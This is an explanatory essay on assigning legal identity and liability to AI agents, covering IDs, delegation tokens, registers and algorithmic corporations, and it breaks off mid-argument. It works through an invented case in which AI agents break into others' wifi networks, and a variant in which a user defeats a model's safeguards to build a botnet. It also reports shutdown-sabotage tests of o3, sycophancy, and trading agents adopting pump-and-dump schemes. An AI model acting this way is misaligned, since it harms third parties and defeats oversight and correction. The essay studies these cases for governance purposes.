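# Legal identities for AI agents as a means of assigning liability and deterring harm

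## Why it is hard to say which AI agent did something

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps and acts on outside systems, such as email, bank accounts or computer networks, with little human review. When an agent causes harm, a court or regulator has to attribute the act, which means establishing which system did it and which person or company it belongs to. Some lawyers and engineers want to make attribution easier by giving agents a legal identity, which can range from a serial number that points to a human to a registered company that AI systems run. Others think such an identity would mostly help people escape blame, or that courts can manage without one.

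Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the difficulty with an invented case set in 2030. A householder has slow internet and taps "Yes" when the Claude app on their phone offers to fix it. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network's performance, others consult an analysis service that runs on GPT-7, and a cluster of small open-source Qwen agents probes the router's settings and surveys nearby access points. The Alexa that manages the house's devices coordinates with them. Twenty minutes later it announces that connectivity can improve by 60 per cent and offers the technical details, which the householder declines.

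Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door. The home network has been using other people's access points, including one on a defence contractor's network. Some AI system had found weaknesses in a wifi set-up feature, entered default passwords and connected, which the FBI agents describe as a felony under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The householder asks Claude to investigate. It turns out that the Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service with its own AI agents, and passed its data to the Claude and GPT agents, which worked out configurations together. An agent identifying itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" authorised one of the routings, but nobody claims that agent. MeshBoost says its agents only relay what users provide, and the Qwen agents shut down months ago.

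A model is the trained software, such as Claude 6.1 or GPT-7. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and task, so the original Claude and its seventeen copies are eighteen instances of one model. A subagent is an instance that another agent starts or instructs to do part of a task. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The first Claude's principal is the householder, but the principal of build 3847.20b is unknown.

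The case raises four separate questions: which system acted, whose act it was in law, who pays, and who is deterred, in the sense that their later behaviour changes. Suppose the logs prove that a Claude subagent entered the default password. The act might still belong in law to the householder, whose request the subagent was carrying out, or to MeshBoost, if one of its agents had wrongly assured the others that the access points were open to the public. An insurer might pay on behalf of either. Arbel and colleagues argue that holding a human accountable achieves no deterrence if that person could not practicably have prevented the harm. This goes slightly too far, since a householder who has paid for such harm once may well stop letting an agent manage the network, even though they won't have learned how to supervise one better.

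*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) breaks the legal side into six questions about each act of an agent: for whom the agent acted, whether that person had authority to do the act and to delegate it, whether they had legal capacity, what rights and obligations follow, how anyone could enforce them, and who is liable for how much. Today's technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a system, but they don't answer any of these questions. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own registration scheme, so they have a reason to overstate this gap. But the home-network case supports them here, because build 3847.20b could have had a valid login and still had no known principal. So does the fact that some banks have begun to block outside agents from customer accounts. A former head of AI at Morgan Stanley, quoted in the paper, attributed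 this to the lack of agreed standards for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer authorised, and deciding who is liable.

Even a complete log might not show which agent was at fault. Artzt and deVadoss observe in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that harm from a chain of agents rarely comes from one defective action. It tends to result from poor data, overly broad permissions and ambiguous instructions interacting, and an agent further down the chain may treat an earlier agent's mistake as fact. In the home-network case, a map that wrongly marked an access point as public could have passed through three companies' systems before anything connected, with no step that looks serious by itself.

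### Six obstacles to counting agents

Arbel and colleagues list six reasons why it is hard to tell one AI agent from another. These reasons affect a lawsuit in different ways.

- An agent can run as a swarm. Arbel and colleagues would count agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, and they concede that such bundles are very hard to find among seventeen copies working on one network. If one copy read that an access point belonged to a defence contractor and a different copy connected to it, a court has no settled way to say whether "the agent" knew.
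- Models from different companies work together. Even sorting by brand fails, since Amazon's Alexa currently runs on a customised version of Claude. A victim faces several developers and service providers, each of which may hold part of the record and has a reason to point at the others.
- The parts of an agent change gradually. A developer updates the weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's output), someone edits the standing instructions, and new conversations pile up. This is the old puzzle of the Ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces it plank by plank. By the time of a trial, the system that experts can test may differ from the one that acted.
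- Instances come and go quickly. One may last for a single router check and another for years. The Qwen agents had gone before anybody complained, so unless someone kept records there is nothing left to examine.
- Copying is easy, and there are several ways to do it. A developer can copy the weights alone, the weights with their instructions, or an agent's entire history, and two copies may each carry a different part of the original's memory. A court order to shut down "the agent" could then remove one copy and leave the others running.
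- Nobody can observe an agent's goals directly. Researchers can inspect a model's billions of weights and still have little idea what they mean, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. Expert evidence about why an agent did something, and so about whether the developer's training or the user's instruction led to it, will involve a good deal of inference from behaviour.

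How much these obstacles matter depends on what the court is trying to do. If the defence contractor only wants to sue a human, it hardly matters whether seventeen copies count as one agent or seventeen, as long as they all trace back to the same householder. Missing records and complicated supply chains are much bigger problems in that case. But if a court wants to penalise the AI agent itself, it has to decide what counts as part of that agent.

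### Thin and thick identification

Arbel and colleagues base two kinds of identification on this difference. Thin identification ties each act of an AI agent to a human or organisation that can answer for it. They compare it to the Know Your Customer rules in finance, which tie transactions to identifiable people to detect money laundering and fraud. Thin identification lets a court know whose conduct to examine for wrongdoing, but it doesn't make anybody liable.

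Tracing an action to an agent is hard partly because some people want to stay hidden. In a variant of the home-network case, a user defeats the safeguards of a GPT-7 instance and has it build a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, through home "optimisation" services. The instance starts fifteen Qwen agents, which lay a trap for an innocent Claude. An agent's name in a log would prove little here, since a program can give a false one. Honest users and developers also have a motive to stay hidden, though a weaker one, because an agent that can be traced to them could expose them to legal claims.

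Thick identification is a more ambitious approach that sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that acted. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are content as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will happily confess to Betty's wrongs, or give Betty her assets before a court can seize them, and only a penalty on both will work. The correct number of agents therefore depends on how their goals are related, and may differ from the number of bodies or AI instances.

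The definition requires only that some collection of systems behaves as if it were pursuing goals and adjusts when its incentives change. The systems need not be conscious or matter morally. Physical continuity, which settles most everyday questions about human identity, is little help here, because a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in several data centres. Existing rules also do not settle what counts as a single agent. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, requires developers to assess the risk that a model escapes their control, but Arbel and colleagues point out that it does not specify how to attribute an escape when the model runs as millions of instances.

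There is a little experimental evidence on where a model might draw the line between itself and its copies. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt warned that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The evidence for that conclusion is thin, because Palisade said other changes had larger effects than this wording, and a dramatic warning about shutdown may affect a model's output for reasons unrelated to how it views its copies.

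Thick identification is worthwhile only if a penalty on an AI system can change what the system does. Blycha and colleagues doubt that it can for agents as people now deploy them. They write that a sanction after the event has no demonstrated effect on what an agent does next.

### Identifiers, registers and legal persons

Proposals for "legal identity" mix up things that a system can have separately, including identifiers and credentials. An identifier is a label that distinguishes one system from another, such as a build number. It may be false, and even an accurate one may not identify a person. A credential is a stronger tool. It is a digitally signed, verifiable statement of who an agent acts for and what it may do.

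A register entry is a public record that links an identifier to other facts, most importantly the person responsible. A car, for example, has a chassis number and a register entry that leads to its keeper, but the car itself owns nothing and owes nobody damages. Blycha and colleagues similarly propose registering each AI system as a "legal object" tied to at least one identified legal person. The entry would give the system no rights or duties of its own.

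Registering an AI agent would not make it a legal person unless a legislature chose to give registration that effect. A legal person is a human or entity that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans have this status from birth, while companies get it through a legal process, usually registration, which is probably why people confuse being registered with being a legal person. Registering a company creates a legal person because a statute gives registration that effect, but registering a car does not create one.

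According to Blycha and colleagues, no legal system has yet given legal personality to an AI system. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has called legal personality for AI a "perhaps radical" option but has not proposed it, as Legal Futures reported in *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*.

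### The legal terms

If an AI agent is not a legal person, a victim has to find a human or company to sue and legal grounds to do so. English law is a convenient source of definitions because the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body, published a statement in July 2026 on how existing law applies to harm from AI. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* summarises the statement; its author, Whittaker, is a member of the expert group that supported the drafting. Other countries' rules differ in detail.

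Negligence is the main route to liability where the parties have no contract. A person is liable in negligence if they owed someone a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused foreseeable harm. On the taskforce's reading, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model usually is not liable if the use was unforeseeable. A negligence inquiry does not always have to wait until someone has identified the AI system that acted and tied it to a human, although Arbel and colleagues claim that it does. A court could ask straight away whether the householder was careless to tap "Yes". English courts also sometimes require proof only that the defendant materially contributed to the harm, rather than proof that it would not have happened but for the defendant's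 act. But if the agent that connected to the contractor's network belonged to a stranger, investigating whether the householder was careless will not help anyone bring that stranger to court.

Product liability makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product even if nobody was careless. In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes this liability, but it currently covers AI only when the system is part of a physical product, such as a robot. Software alone probably doesn't count as "goods", so the Act probably wouldn't cover the Claude app in the home-network case. The Law Commission intends to review this point.

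Vicarious liability is one person's liability for a wrong committed by another, as when an employer is liable for an employee who injures someone in the course of the job. The employer need not have done anything wrong. Because an AI system is not a legal person, nobody can be vicariously liable for what the system itself does, though an employer remains liable for a human employee who misuses one. In the home-network case, if a human technician employed by MeshBoost had connected to the contractor's network in the course of the job, the contractor could have claimed against MeshBoost without proving that the company was at fault. If an AI agent made the connection instead, the contractor could not make that claim under English law and would need another ground, such as negligence by MeshBoost itself.

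Limited liability means that a company's owners normally lose no more than they put into it. If a company holds £50,000 and a court awards £2 million against it, the victim may collect only £50,000, and the owners normally don't have to pay the rest. A defendant with too few assets to pay is called judgment-proof, whether it is a company or a person. Veil piercing is a court's decision to make the owners pay the company's debts because they abused the company form. Typical grounds are that they gave the company far too little capital, mixed its money with their own, or used it to hide a fraud. Owners also remain liable for their own wrongs, such as instructing the company to do something unlawful.

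There are roughly four positions on legal identity for AI agents. Some people want every agent traced to a human or company and see no need for more. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose the A-corp, or "algorithmic corporation", a registered company that humans own and AI systems run. Others would accept companies with no human in charge, which the legal scholar Shawn Bayern argues existing business law already makes possible. Opponents would give AI agents no legal identity of their own, and the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning algorithms from running businesses. The four groups disagree about whether investigators can trace harmful acts in practice, whether penalties on an entity change what an AI system does, whether a separate entity shields the people behind it, and whether courts and regulators need anything they do not already have.

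## The view that every agent should be traced to a human or company

People and companies build, deploy and instruct AI agents. They also own assets that a court can seize, and judges have long experience of deciding when someone is liable for harm caused by their employee, animal or machine. Supporters of thin identification conclude that the law lacks only a reliable way to link an agent to the person or company behind it. In the home-network case, linking build 3847.20b to its principal would give the defence contractor someone to sue, and ordinary law could decide the claim. Arbel and colleagues also want this link, but they don't think human liability is enough on its own.

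The history of legal personality gives this view some support. Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that legal personality for AI agents is neither necessary nor sufficient. Legal systems have treated some nonhuman things as persons for two thousand years, including companies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers. Each has acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position, and making the agent a legal person wouldn't produce one.

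### What an agent's ID would contain

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, suggest making this link by labelling each instance of a model rather than the model as a whole, because one user's instance may be running a scam while others are booking appointments. They define an instance as roughly one chat session, meaning one user and the history of that user's exchanges with the system. Existing labels don't identify instances. An API token, the password-like string that lets a program use an online service, usually identifies a customer of that service and can't be used to track an agent from one service to another.

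The ID has two parts, an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a string that combines a number for the system (such as a particular version of ChatGPT) with a number for the instance. The attributes are any other facts that might help someone dealing with the agent, such as safety test results, earlier incidents, its standing instructions, and the IDs of the instances that started it or that it started. The attributes need not include the user's name, because the company running the agent can keep its own record of which account each ID belongs to.

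The links between instances matter most for liability. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent starts several subagents, perhaps through different AI companies, and has each one make scam phone calls. The telephone company records a subagent's ID with every call. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the AI companies, get a warrant for the logs if they need one, and follow the links up to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might already be able to find the user by tracing internet addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time.

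The deployer, meaning the company that runs the system for users, would issue the IDs. It can create one whenever a user opens a new chat, keep the same one when the user reloads a saved session, and assign a new system number when a customer retrains the model. But a user can write a program at home that combines the answers of two hosted instances, and neither deployer will know this third system exists. A user can also break the link between two sessions by copying text from one to the other by hand.

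The bank, telephone company or other agent receiving the ID would check that nobody altered it on the way, that the named issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Chan and colleagues think existing technology can support all three checks. Encrypted connections prevent alteration. A digital signature shows who issued the ID, because only the holder of a secret key can make the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Similar methods can bind an ID to a particular agent's output, so that another agent can't use it. These methods don't guarantee that the ID's contents are true, because a deployer can sign an ID that contains a mistake.

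People with something to hide have little reason to adopt an ID voluntarily, but Chan and colleagues expect pressure to come from the businesses that agents deal with. A government could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large transfer, and online services could limit how many requests an agent without one may send. They compare this to HTTPS, the standard for encrypted websites, which became normal without central enforcement because browsers and search engines favoured sites that used it. For now they recommend only limited trials, mainly where agents move money or contact people. Agents without IDs could still use services during these trials, so the trials would mostly identify agents whose users didn't mind being found.

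People who run a model on their own computers have no deployer to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a website, but not who the applicant is. A similar service for agents would issue reliable IDs without tying them to a responsible person, so thin identification would need an issuer that also checks identity.

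### Signed permission

An ID shows a bank which agent it is dealing with, but not whether the customer agreed to the payment. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, by South, Marro and colleagues, including Chan (2025), proposes a way to show that agreement by extending two widely used standards to agents. OAuth 2.0, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets someone allow, for example, an online calendar to read their airline bookings without giving it the airline password. OpenID Connect, from the OpenID Foundation, adds a way to prove who the user is.

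1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a signed token describing the user.
2. The user registers the agent with that provider, perhaps automatically on creating a new assistant. The agent gets a token of its own, with an identifier and possibly details of its abilities and limits.
3. The user signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and sets out what the agent may do, when the permission expires, and where others can check whether the user has revoked it.
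4. The agent presents these tokens to, say, an airline. The airline checks the signatures, the scope, the expiry date and any revocation, and then accepts or refuses the request.

Subagents complicate this, because permission has to pass down a chain without growing. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes cryptographic methods that stop an agent from passing on more authority than it received. It also describes VERA, a system that handles revocation when several chains of permission lead to one shared agent. Revoking one chain leaves the agent usable as long as another valid chain reaches it.

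Permissions are harder to write than to sign. Instructions in ordinary language are easy to write, but words like "sensitive data" are vague, and an attacker can trick a language model into ignoring them. South and colleagues therefore propose that the model translate the user's wishes into exact rules about which files and services the agent may use. The user would approve the rules, and conventional software would enforce them. An agent with no access to the financial folders couldn't open them even if somebody tricked it. This protection depends on the user checking the rules, and people who see too many approval requests start granting them without reading.

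Delegation tokens would also give courts better evidence. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a deal can bind a principal if an outsider reasonably thought the agent had authority to make it. A signed grant would let the outsider check that authority instead of relying on appearances. This helps a business that has contracted with an agent. It does less for the defence contractor, which never agreed to anything, because an agent that gets in with a default password has no reason to show a credential.

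The strength of the link also depends on the identity it leads to, which South and colleagues would allow to be as simple as an email account. A government could supply a more reliable one. In *Before we power businesses with AI agents*, Vahtras (2026) argues for a registration framework for AI agents. She heads Estonia's e-Residency programme, which gives people in other countries a state-issued digital identity for signing documents and running Estonian companies online. If someone used such an identity to register an agent, the agent's identifier would lead to someone whose identity a government had already checked.

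Payment companies are already building parts of this system. *Provable Authority* (2026) lists protocols from Google, from OpenAI with Stripe, and from Visa. In Google's version, the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of one transaction, which makes it hard to reuse for a different purchase. Visa's version lets merchants authenticate visiting agents. Progress has been slower elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) said it was too early to tell whether identity schemes for agents would work at scale, and Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) still described the work as early-stage in August 2026.

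### Whose act it is in law

Suppose the contractor traces build 3847.20b to MeshBoost. MeshBoost might reply that nobody there intended to break into anything. Many legal rules depend on intention, and Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that people could escape those rules by using software that has no intentions in the human sense. They propose objective standards. A court would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and would ask whether the people who designed and used it took reasonable care.

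Ayres and Balkin argue that it is fair to judge an AI agent's conduct without proof of intent. Courts sometimes require proof of what a person had in mind because a looser test would frighten people out of lawful behaviour. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, for example, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online-threat cases to show that the speaker had some understanding that the words were threatening. Ayres and Balkin argue that this concern doesn't apply to software, which can't be frightened into silence and has no liberty to protect. They are right about the software, but its developers can be frightened, and a company that fears claims over false statements may also block a good deal of harmless output. The standard of care should therefore be set with some caution.

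Ayres and Balkin describe three ways to hold a human or company liable. A principal would be liable for what an agent does on its behalf, much as an employer is liable for an employee. Anyone who designed, trained or supervised an agent carelessly would be liable for that carelessness. A company that hosts a program for others would have to make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. The first would matter most to the contractor, which could then claim against MeshBoost without proving fault. Ayres and Balkin argue that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a person with a program. This principle is sensible, but English courts don't yet apply it to AI, so more is missing than a reliable link from each agent to a human or company.

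Victims can struggle even when everyone knows which machine was responsible. In 2015 a robot at a car plant entered an area where it wasn't supposed to be and killed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband sued five robotics companies. Diamantis (2021) explains in *Algorithms Acting Badly* that her husband couldn't simply argue that one of them had killed her, and had to find an earlier careless act that led indirectly to her death. None of the remaining defendants had settled when Diamantis wrote. Under his "beneficial-control account", courts could treat an algorithm's conduct as the company's own. The law already treats employees' conduct this way because companies control it and benefit from it, and he thinks both reasons extend to corporate algorithms. This would have spared Holbrook's husband the search for an earlier act, but a court would still have had to decide which company controlled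 the robot.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper from Stanford's CodeX centre, gives the fullest argument that courts can trace AI agents' actions to people or companies without making AI systems legal persons. It separates status (whether something is a legal person), attribution (whose act and intention the law takes something to be), and governance (ways of managing risk and paying victims, such as regulation and insurance). In *Anderson v. TikTok*, for instance, a US appeals court settled attribution by treating the output of TikTok's recommendation algorithm as TikTok's own expression, without discussing whether the algorithm was a person.

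It might seem that a court which finds that an AI system acted intentionally has made it a person in all but name. Gervais and Nay disagree, because attribution works for one legal purpose at a time. A system's behaviour could count as intentional in a claim for damages without counting as intentional in a criminal trial. The human principal remains liable, and the system gains no right to own property or sue. They propose five factors for deciding when to treat its conduct as intentional:

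- how far the system chose its own means, beyond what anyone told it to do;
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles;
- whether its designers built it to win people's trust;
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour;
- whether it operated in a risky setting, such as healthcare, or with vulnerable people.

Gervais and Nay tested the second factor. In fifty trials with repeated failures, their agents sometimes gave up but never drifted to a different goal. Only the first two factors are evidence of purpose, though, because being hard to explain doesn't make an act more likely to be intentional. Gervais and Nay include opacity because victims can't prove something that nobody can reconstruct, and they suggest that courts draw conclusions against a defendant who controlled a system but can't explain it. This would work better as a rule of evidence than as a sign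 of intention. The law firm Jones Walker, writing on Mondaq, also cautions that the factors are not yet a recognised legal test.

The three theories divide responsibility in similar ways.

| | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | Reasonable care in design, training, testing and updates, including against foreseeable misuse | Reasonable safety of what it hosts; answers for agents acting on its behalf | Reasonable care in giving instructions and in checking output before publishing it |
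| Diamantis | Answers for algorithms that it controls and benefits from | Answers for algorithms that it controls and benefits from | Outside the theory, unless the user is a company |
| Gervais and Nay | Architecture, training data and objectives | Setting, safeguards and who gets access | Whether and how to rely on the output |

Gervais and Nay add integrators, the firms that build an agent into a business's routine work. None of these theories offers a formula for dividing damages among several careless parties. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, tries to base the division on how the user and the agent interacted. If the user employed the agent purely as a tool, the ordinary law on defective products and missing warnings applies. Yao distinguishes these cases from those in which the user and agent planned together and those in which the agent strayed on its own. The householder's case remains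 hard to classify, because tapping "Yes" was hardly joint planning, but the agents that joined the contractor's network were still working on the task the householder had approved.

A hijacked agent is more awkward for supporters of thin identification, because the human or company it is traced to is also a victim of the crime. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, 2026), Adrian McCullagh argues that developers and deployers are ordinarily liable for a hacked system only if their own conduct added to the risk, for example through poor security. If they were careful and nobody finds the hacker, the injured person may get nothing. McCullagh thinks this gap is a reason to consider liability without fault or compulsory insurance. Gervais and Nay likewise suggest insurance or shared compensation funds where fault is too hard to prove. These remedies would not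 require making the agent a legal person.

### Who gets to see the name

Traceable agents could also make it easy to watch the people who use them. The record of an agent's activity might show that its user booked a clinic appointment, renewed a political magazine and contacted a divorce lawyer. Chan and colleagues accept that times and activity records could reveal who the user is even if the ID contains no name. A deployer's list matching IDs to accounts could leak, or a government could demand it. Advertisers and political campaigns could learn to recognise particular agents and try to steer them. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target an agent and its user, or steal the IDs. In the scheme South and colleagues propose, the identity provider could see every service an agent logs in to.

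How serious this is depends on who sees the principal's name. If every agent had to give it to every counterparty, the clinic, the magazine and the lawyer would all have it, as would any website the agent visited on the way. Payment cards show that such wide disclosure isn't necessary. A shop needs a card number and the bank's approval, while the bank keeps the customer's full details and the police can get them through legal process.

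Hadfield and colleagues propose something similar for agents. Their proposal is based on a workshop they held in August 2026 with 25 people from universities, AI companies, industry, standards bodies and regulators. A principal would register an agent with an independent registry and receive a pseudonymous identifier. A counterparty could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask for parts of the agent's profile, such as the models it uses and what it has permission to do. A neutral third party could hold the sensitive details and release them only through due process, after the agent caused harm. A bank could still ask for the principal's name before a large transfer, much as people show identification to open an account but not to pay in cash.

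Hadfield and colleagues call for "pairwise" identifiers, a term that normally means an agent shows a different one to each counterparty, so that the clinic and the magazine can't match their records. This would give more privacy than the licence plate they compare the identifier to, since a plate looks the same to everyone and cameras can use it to follow a car across a city. However, in another of the scenarios that Chan and colleagues describe, a malfunctioning agent starts spamming several websites, and its deployer notices because the sites all report the same ID. With pairwise identifiers, only the registry could tell that the complaints concerned one agent.

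Revealing names only on legal order protects people well against snooping by businesses. It protects them less well against governments, because it depends on courts turning down improper requests, and a registry of everyone's agents would also attract hackers. Using several registries would limit the damage from a breach. So would the credentials South and colleagues discuss, which let an agent prove a single fact, such as its spending limit, without contacting a central provider each time. This privacy would make it harder for victims to find out whom to sue. A defence contractor can afford to go to court for a name, but someone who has lost £300 to a stranger's agent probably can't, so a registry would need a cheap way to handle small claims.

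## A registered company owned by humans and run by AI systems

Even if a registry could quickly and cheaply link an agent's identifier to a person or company, the victim could still sue only them. Arbel and colleagues think this often won't be enough, because the person may be abroad, dead, hard to find or judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance would help with some of these problems, but their main argument concerns people who are easy to find and able to pay.

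They imagine a legal system that could hold only Wal-Mart liable when one of its employees went on a killing spree. Wal-Mart would sometimes deserve it, because a manager may have ordered the killings, company policy may have encouraged them, or better screening could easily have prevented them. But managers rarely order murders, and a violent employee usually acts for private reasons that the company couldn't have discovered. No employer can watch all its staff all the time. The employee knows what he is planning and can easily prevent the killings by not committing them, so courts need to be able to punish him too. Under US agency law, people remain liable for their own wrongs even when they act on someone else's behalf.

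People who make and use AI agents are often in Wal-Mart's position, according to Arbel and colleagues. They may train, deploy and instruct an agent carefully and still not know what goals it is pursuing or what it will decide. They could review every decision, but then the agent would save them little work.

An agent's goals are hard to know because they come from several places. Developers reward a model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones, and the model generalises from these examples, sometimes wrongly, much as a puppy scolded for urinating in the living room may conclude that the bedroom is fine. Developers also reward models for solving problems with checkable answers, which seems to make them inclined to persist until they reach an objective. The operator's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent comes across during the task also shape its goals. The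 resulting behaviour can be unexpected. One version of ChatGPT flattered users so much that it reinforced paranoid and suicidal thoughts, and AI agents trained to trade shares have, without being asked, developed "pump-and-dump" strategies, which push up a price to sell at the top.

AI agents differ from Wal-Mart employees in two ways that weaken the comparison. A developer can retrain a model, and a user can choose a different model or restrict its access, whereas Wal-Mart can't rewrite an employee's character. Liability for humans can therefore do more to prevent harm by AI agents than to prevent murders by shop employees. An employee also has savings and a life outside work that a court can threaten, whereas an AI agent has nothing to lose until somebody gives it something, as the A-corp is meant to do.

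### What the company would be

As a legal person, an A-corp could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Arbel and colleagues expect this to be useful to owners as well as courts, because people will want agents to buy and sell things for them without having access to their whole bank account. Someone could instead put $500 into an A-corp and let Claude spend only that.

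The company form also avoids some of the difficulties of counting agents. An ordinary company remains the same legal person even after all its staff have changed, and a court can hold it responsible even if nobody discovers which employee was at fault. If the seventeen copies of Claude in the home-network case had all worked for one A-corp, a court wouldn't have to decide whether they were one agent or seventeen. It also wouldn't matter that the Qwen agents had shut down, provided they had worked for the same company.

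Founders would have to disclose who owns the company, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was publicly recorded, as with land. Many US states require much less. Delaware, for example, lets people form a limited liability company by giving little more than the address of its office and the name and address of an agent who accepts legal documents. Each A-corp would also have a unique identifier made up of letters and numbers, because companies with similar names are easy to confuse. States already give companies such identifiers, but customers rarely see them. An A-corp would present its identifier in every interaction, with cryptographic proof that the identifier was its own.

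This proof matters because the law would treat anything an AI system did under an A-corp's credential as the company's own act. The rule is stricter than the one for ordinary companies, which can sometimes avoid liability when an employee injures someone by showing that the act had nothing to do with the job. An A-corp couldn't make this argument. It also couldn't plead that a subagent had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise the subagent as a separate actor. The rule would fill the gap in English law described earlier. If MeshBoost's agents worked for an A-corp and acted under its credential, their acts would be the A-corp's own, and the defence contractor wouldn't need to rely on vicarious liability.

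Arbel and colleagues would give the owners limited liability by default. They argue that existing exceptions, such as veil piercing and liability for one's own carelessness, would cover many of the cases where a human could have prevented the harm. They also think limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps before any law required it. If experience shows that owners should pay more, they would accept easier veil piercing or, in the extreme, unlimited liability.

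### How the keys work

A court can find out whether an ordinary company has agreed to something by asking whom the shareholders elected as directors, whom the directors hired as managers, and whom the managers employed. These are all human beings, and Delaware requires directors to be human. This method wouldn't work for an A-corp, because there is no settled way to tell which AI system is the manager and whether it is the same one as last week.

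An A-corp would act through digital signatures. When the company is formed, its owner gives an AI manager a secret master key. With this key, the manager can spend the company's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. It can also issue tokens with narrower permissions, much like the delegation tokens that South and colleagues propose. In the home-network case, Arbel and colleagues give the first Claude the master key to "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291".

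| Holder | What the key or token permits |
|---|---|
| The first Claude | Anything the company may lawfully do |
| Claude instance 1 | Inspecting the network settings, but not changing them |
| Claude instance 5 | Investigating optimisation services, but not paying for one without permission |
| Claude instance 12 | Purchases of up to $100 |
| GPT-7 | Viewing the settings in order to give advice |
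| Qwen agents | Viewing nearby routers and taking notes |

Suppose instance 12 buys a mapping service for $80 and the householder disputes the charge.

1. The seller produces the signed order, which shows that the buyer used instance 12's token.
2. The token leads to the key that issued it, which in this case is the master key. If several agents had passed permission down a chain, investigators would follow each link.
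3. A public register shows that the master key belongs to A-corp #47291.
4. The ownership record leads to the householder.

None of this requires instance 12 to still exist. The workplace messaging service Slack already uses similar permissions. It lets an employee post messages because her login is valid, without checking whether she is the same person as yesterday. If a thief takes her laptop, the company can cancel her access without changing anyone else's.

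The method works for purchases because a seller can refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't sign. It works less well for break-ins, since an intruding agent has no reason to sign anything. Arbel and colleagues introduce their audit trail as a way to investigate unauthorised access to a network, but the signature they trace is for a purchase. A token that allows the Qwen agents only to look at routers wouldn't physically stop them from connecting to one. In law, an A-corp that hasn't used its credential has done nothing, so the contractor might find it harder to hold the company responsible for the break-in than for the $80 purchase. Any statute creating A-corps should therefore let courts attribute unsigned acts to them using ordinary evidence, such as server logs.

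### The public register

Before lending to an ordinary company, a bank looks it up in a state register, finds out who manages it, and contacts those people to confirm that the person requesting the loan speaks for them. This may involve notarised documents or a board resolution, and can take days. The register of A-corps would list each company's public keys, which anyone could use to check its signatures in a fraction of a second. Web browsers already check websites in a similar way, by following a chain of digital certificates back to a trusted authority. For A-corps, that authority would be the state or a body it appointed.

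The register could also publish what each agent may do. An entry might allow an agent, until a certain date, to trade one class of assets but not another and to commit the company to no more than $10,000. A transaction outside these limits would fail. Like signed delegation tokens, these entries would prevent many disputes about apparent authority.

It's less clear who would bear the loss if a seller skipped the check and let instance 12 spend $500. The A-corp can't plead that a subagent exceeded its authority, which suggests that it should pay. But the register limits instance 12 to $100, which suggests that the purchase was invalid. It would be better to make the seller bear the loss, since the seller could have avoided it with a check that takes less than a second.

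Publishing an agent's spending limits would weaken its position in negotiations, because a supplier who can see that it may spend $10,000 has little reason to accept $6,000. A register that only confirmed or rejected a proposed price would reveal less. Public ownership records could also reveal too much. Arbel and colleagues compare the credential to a payment card and say the other party to a deal wouldn't ordinarily need to learn the owner's name. Yet they also want owners disclosed and changes of ownership publicly recorded. If anyone could look up the owner of A-corp #47291, the credential would no longer be like a payment card. The register would probably have to show keys and permissions to everyone but release owners' names only through legal process, much as Hadfield and colleagues propose for agents' identifiers.

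### Why the company might behave like a single agent

Everything described so far serves thin identification, and a signed ID tied to a human could do most of it without a new kind of company. The distinctive claim for the A-corp is that it would also produce thick identification. On this view, the AI systems would sort themselves into groups with coherent goals, so nobody would have to look inside them or decide how many there were. The argument has five steps.

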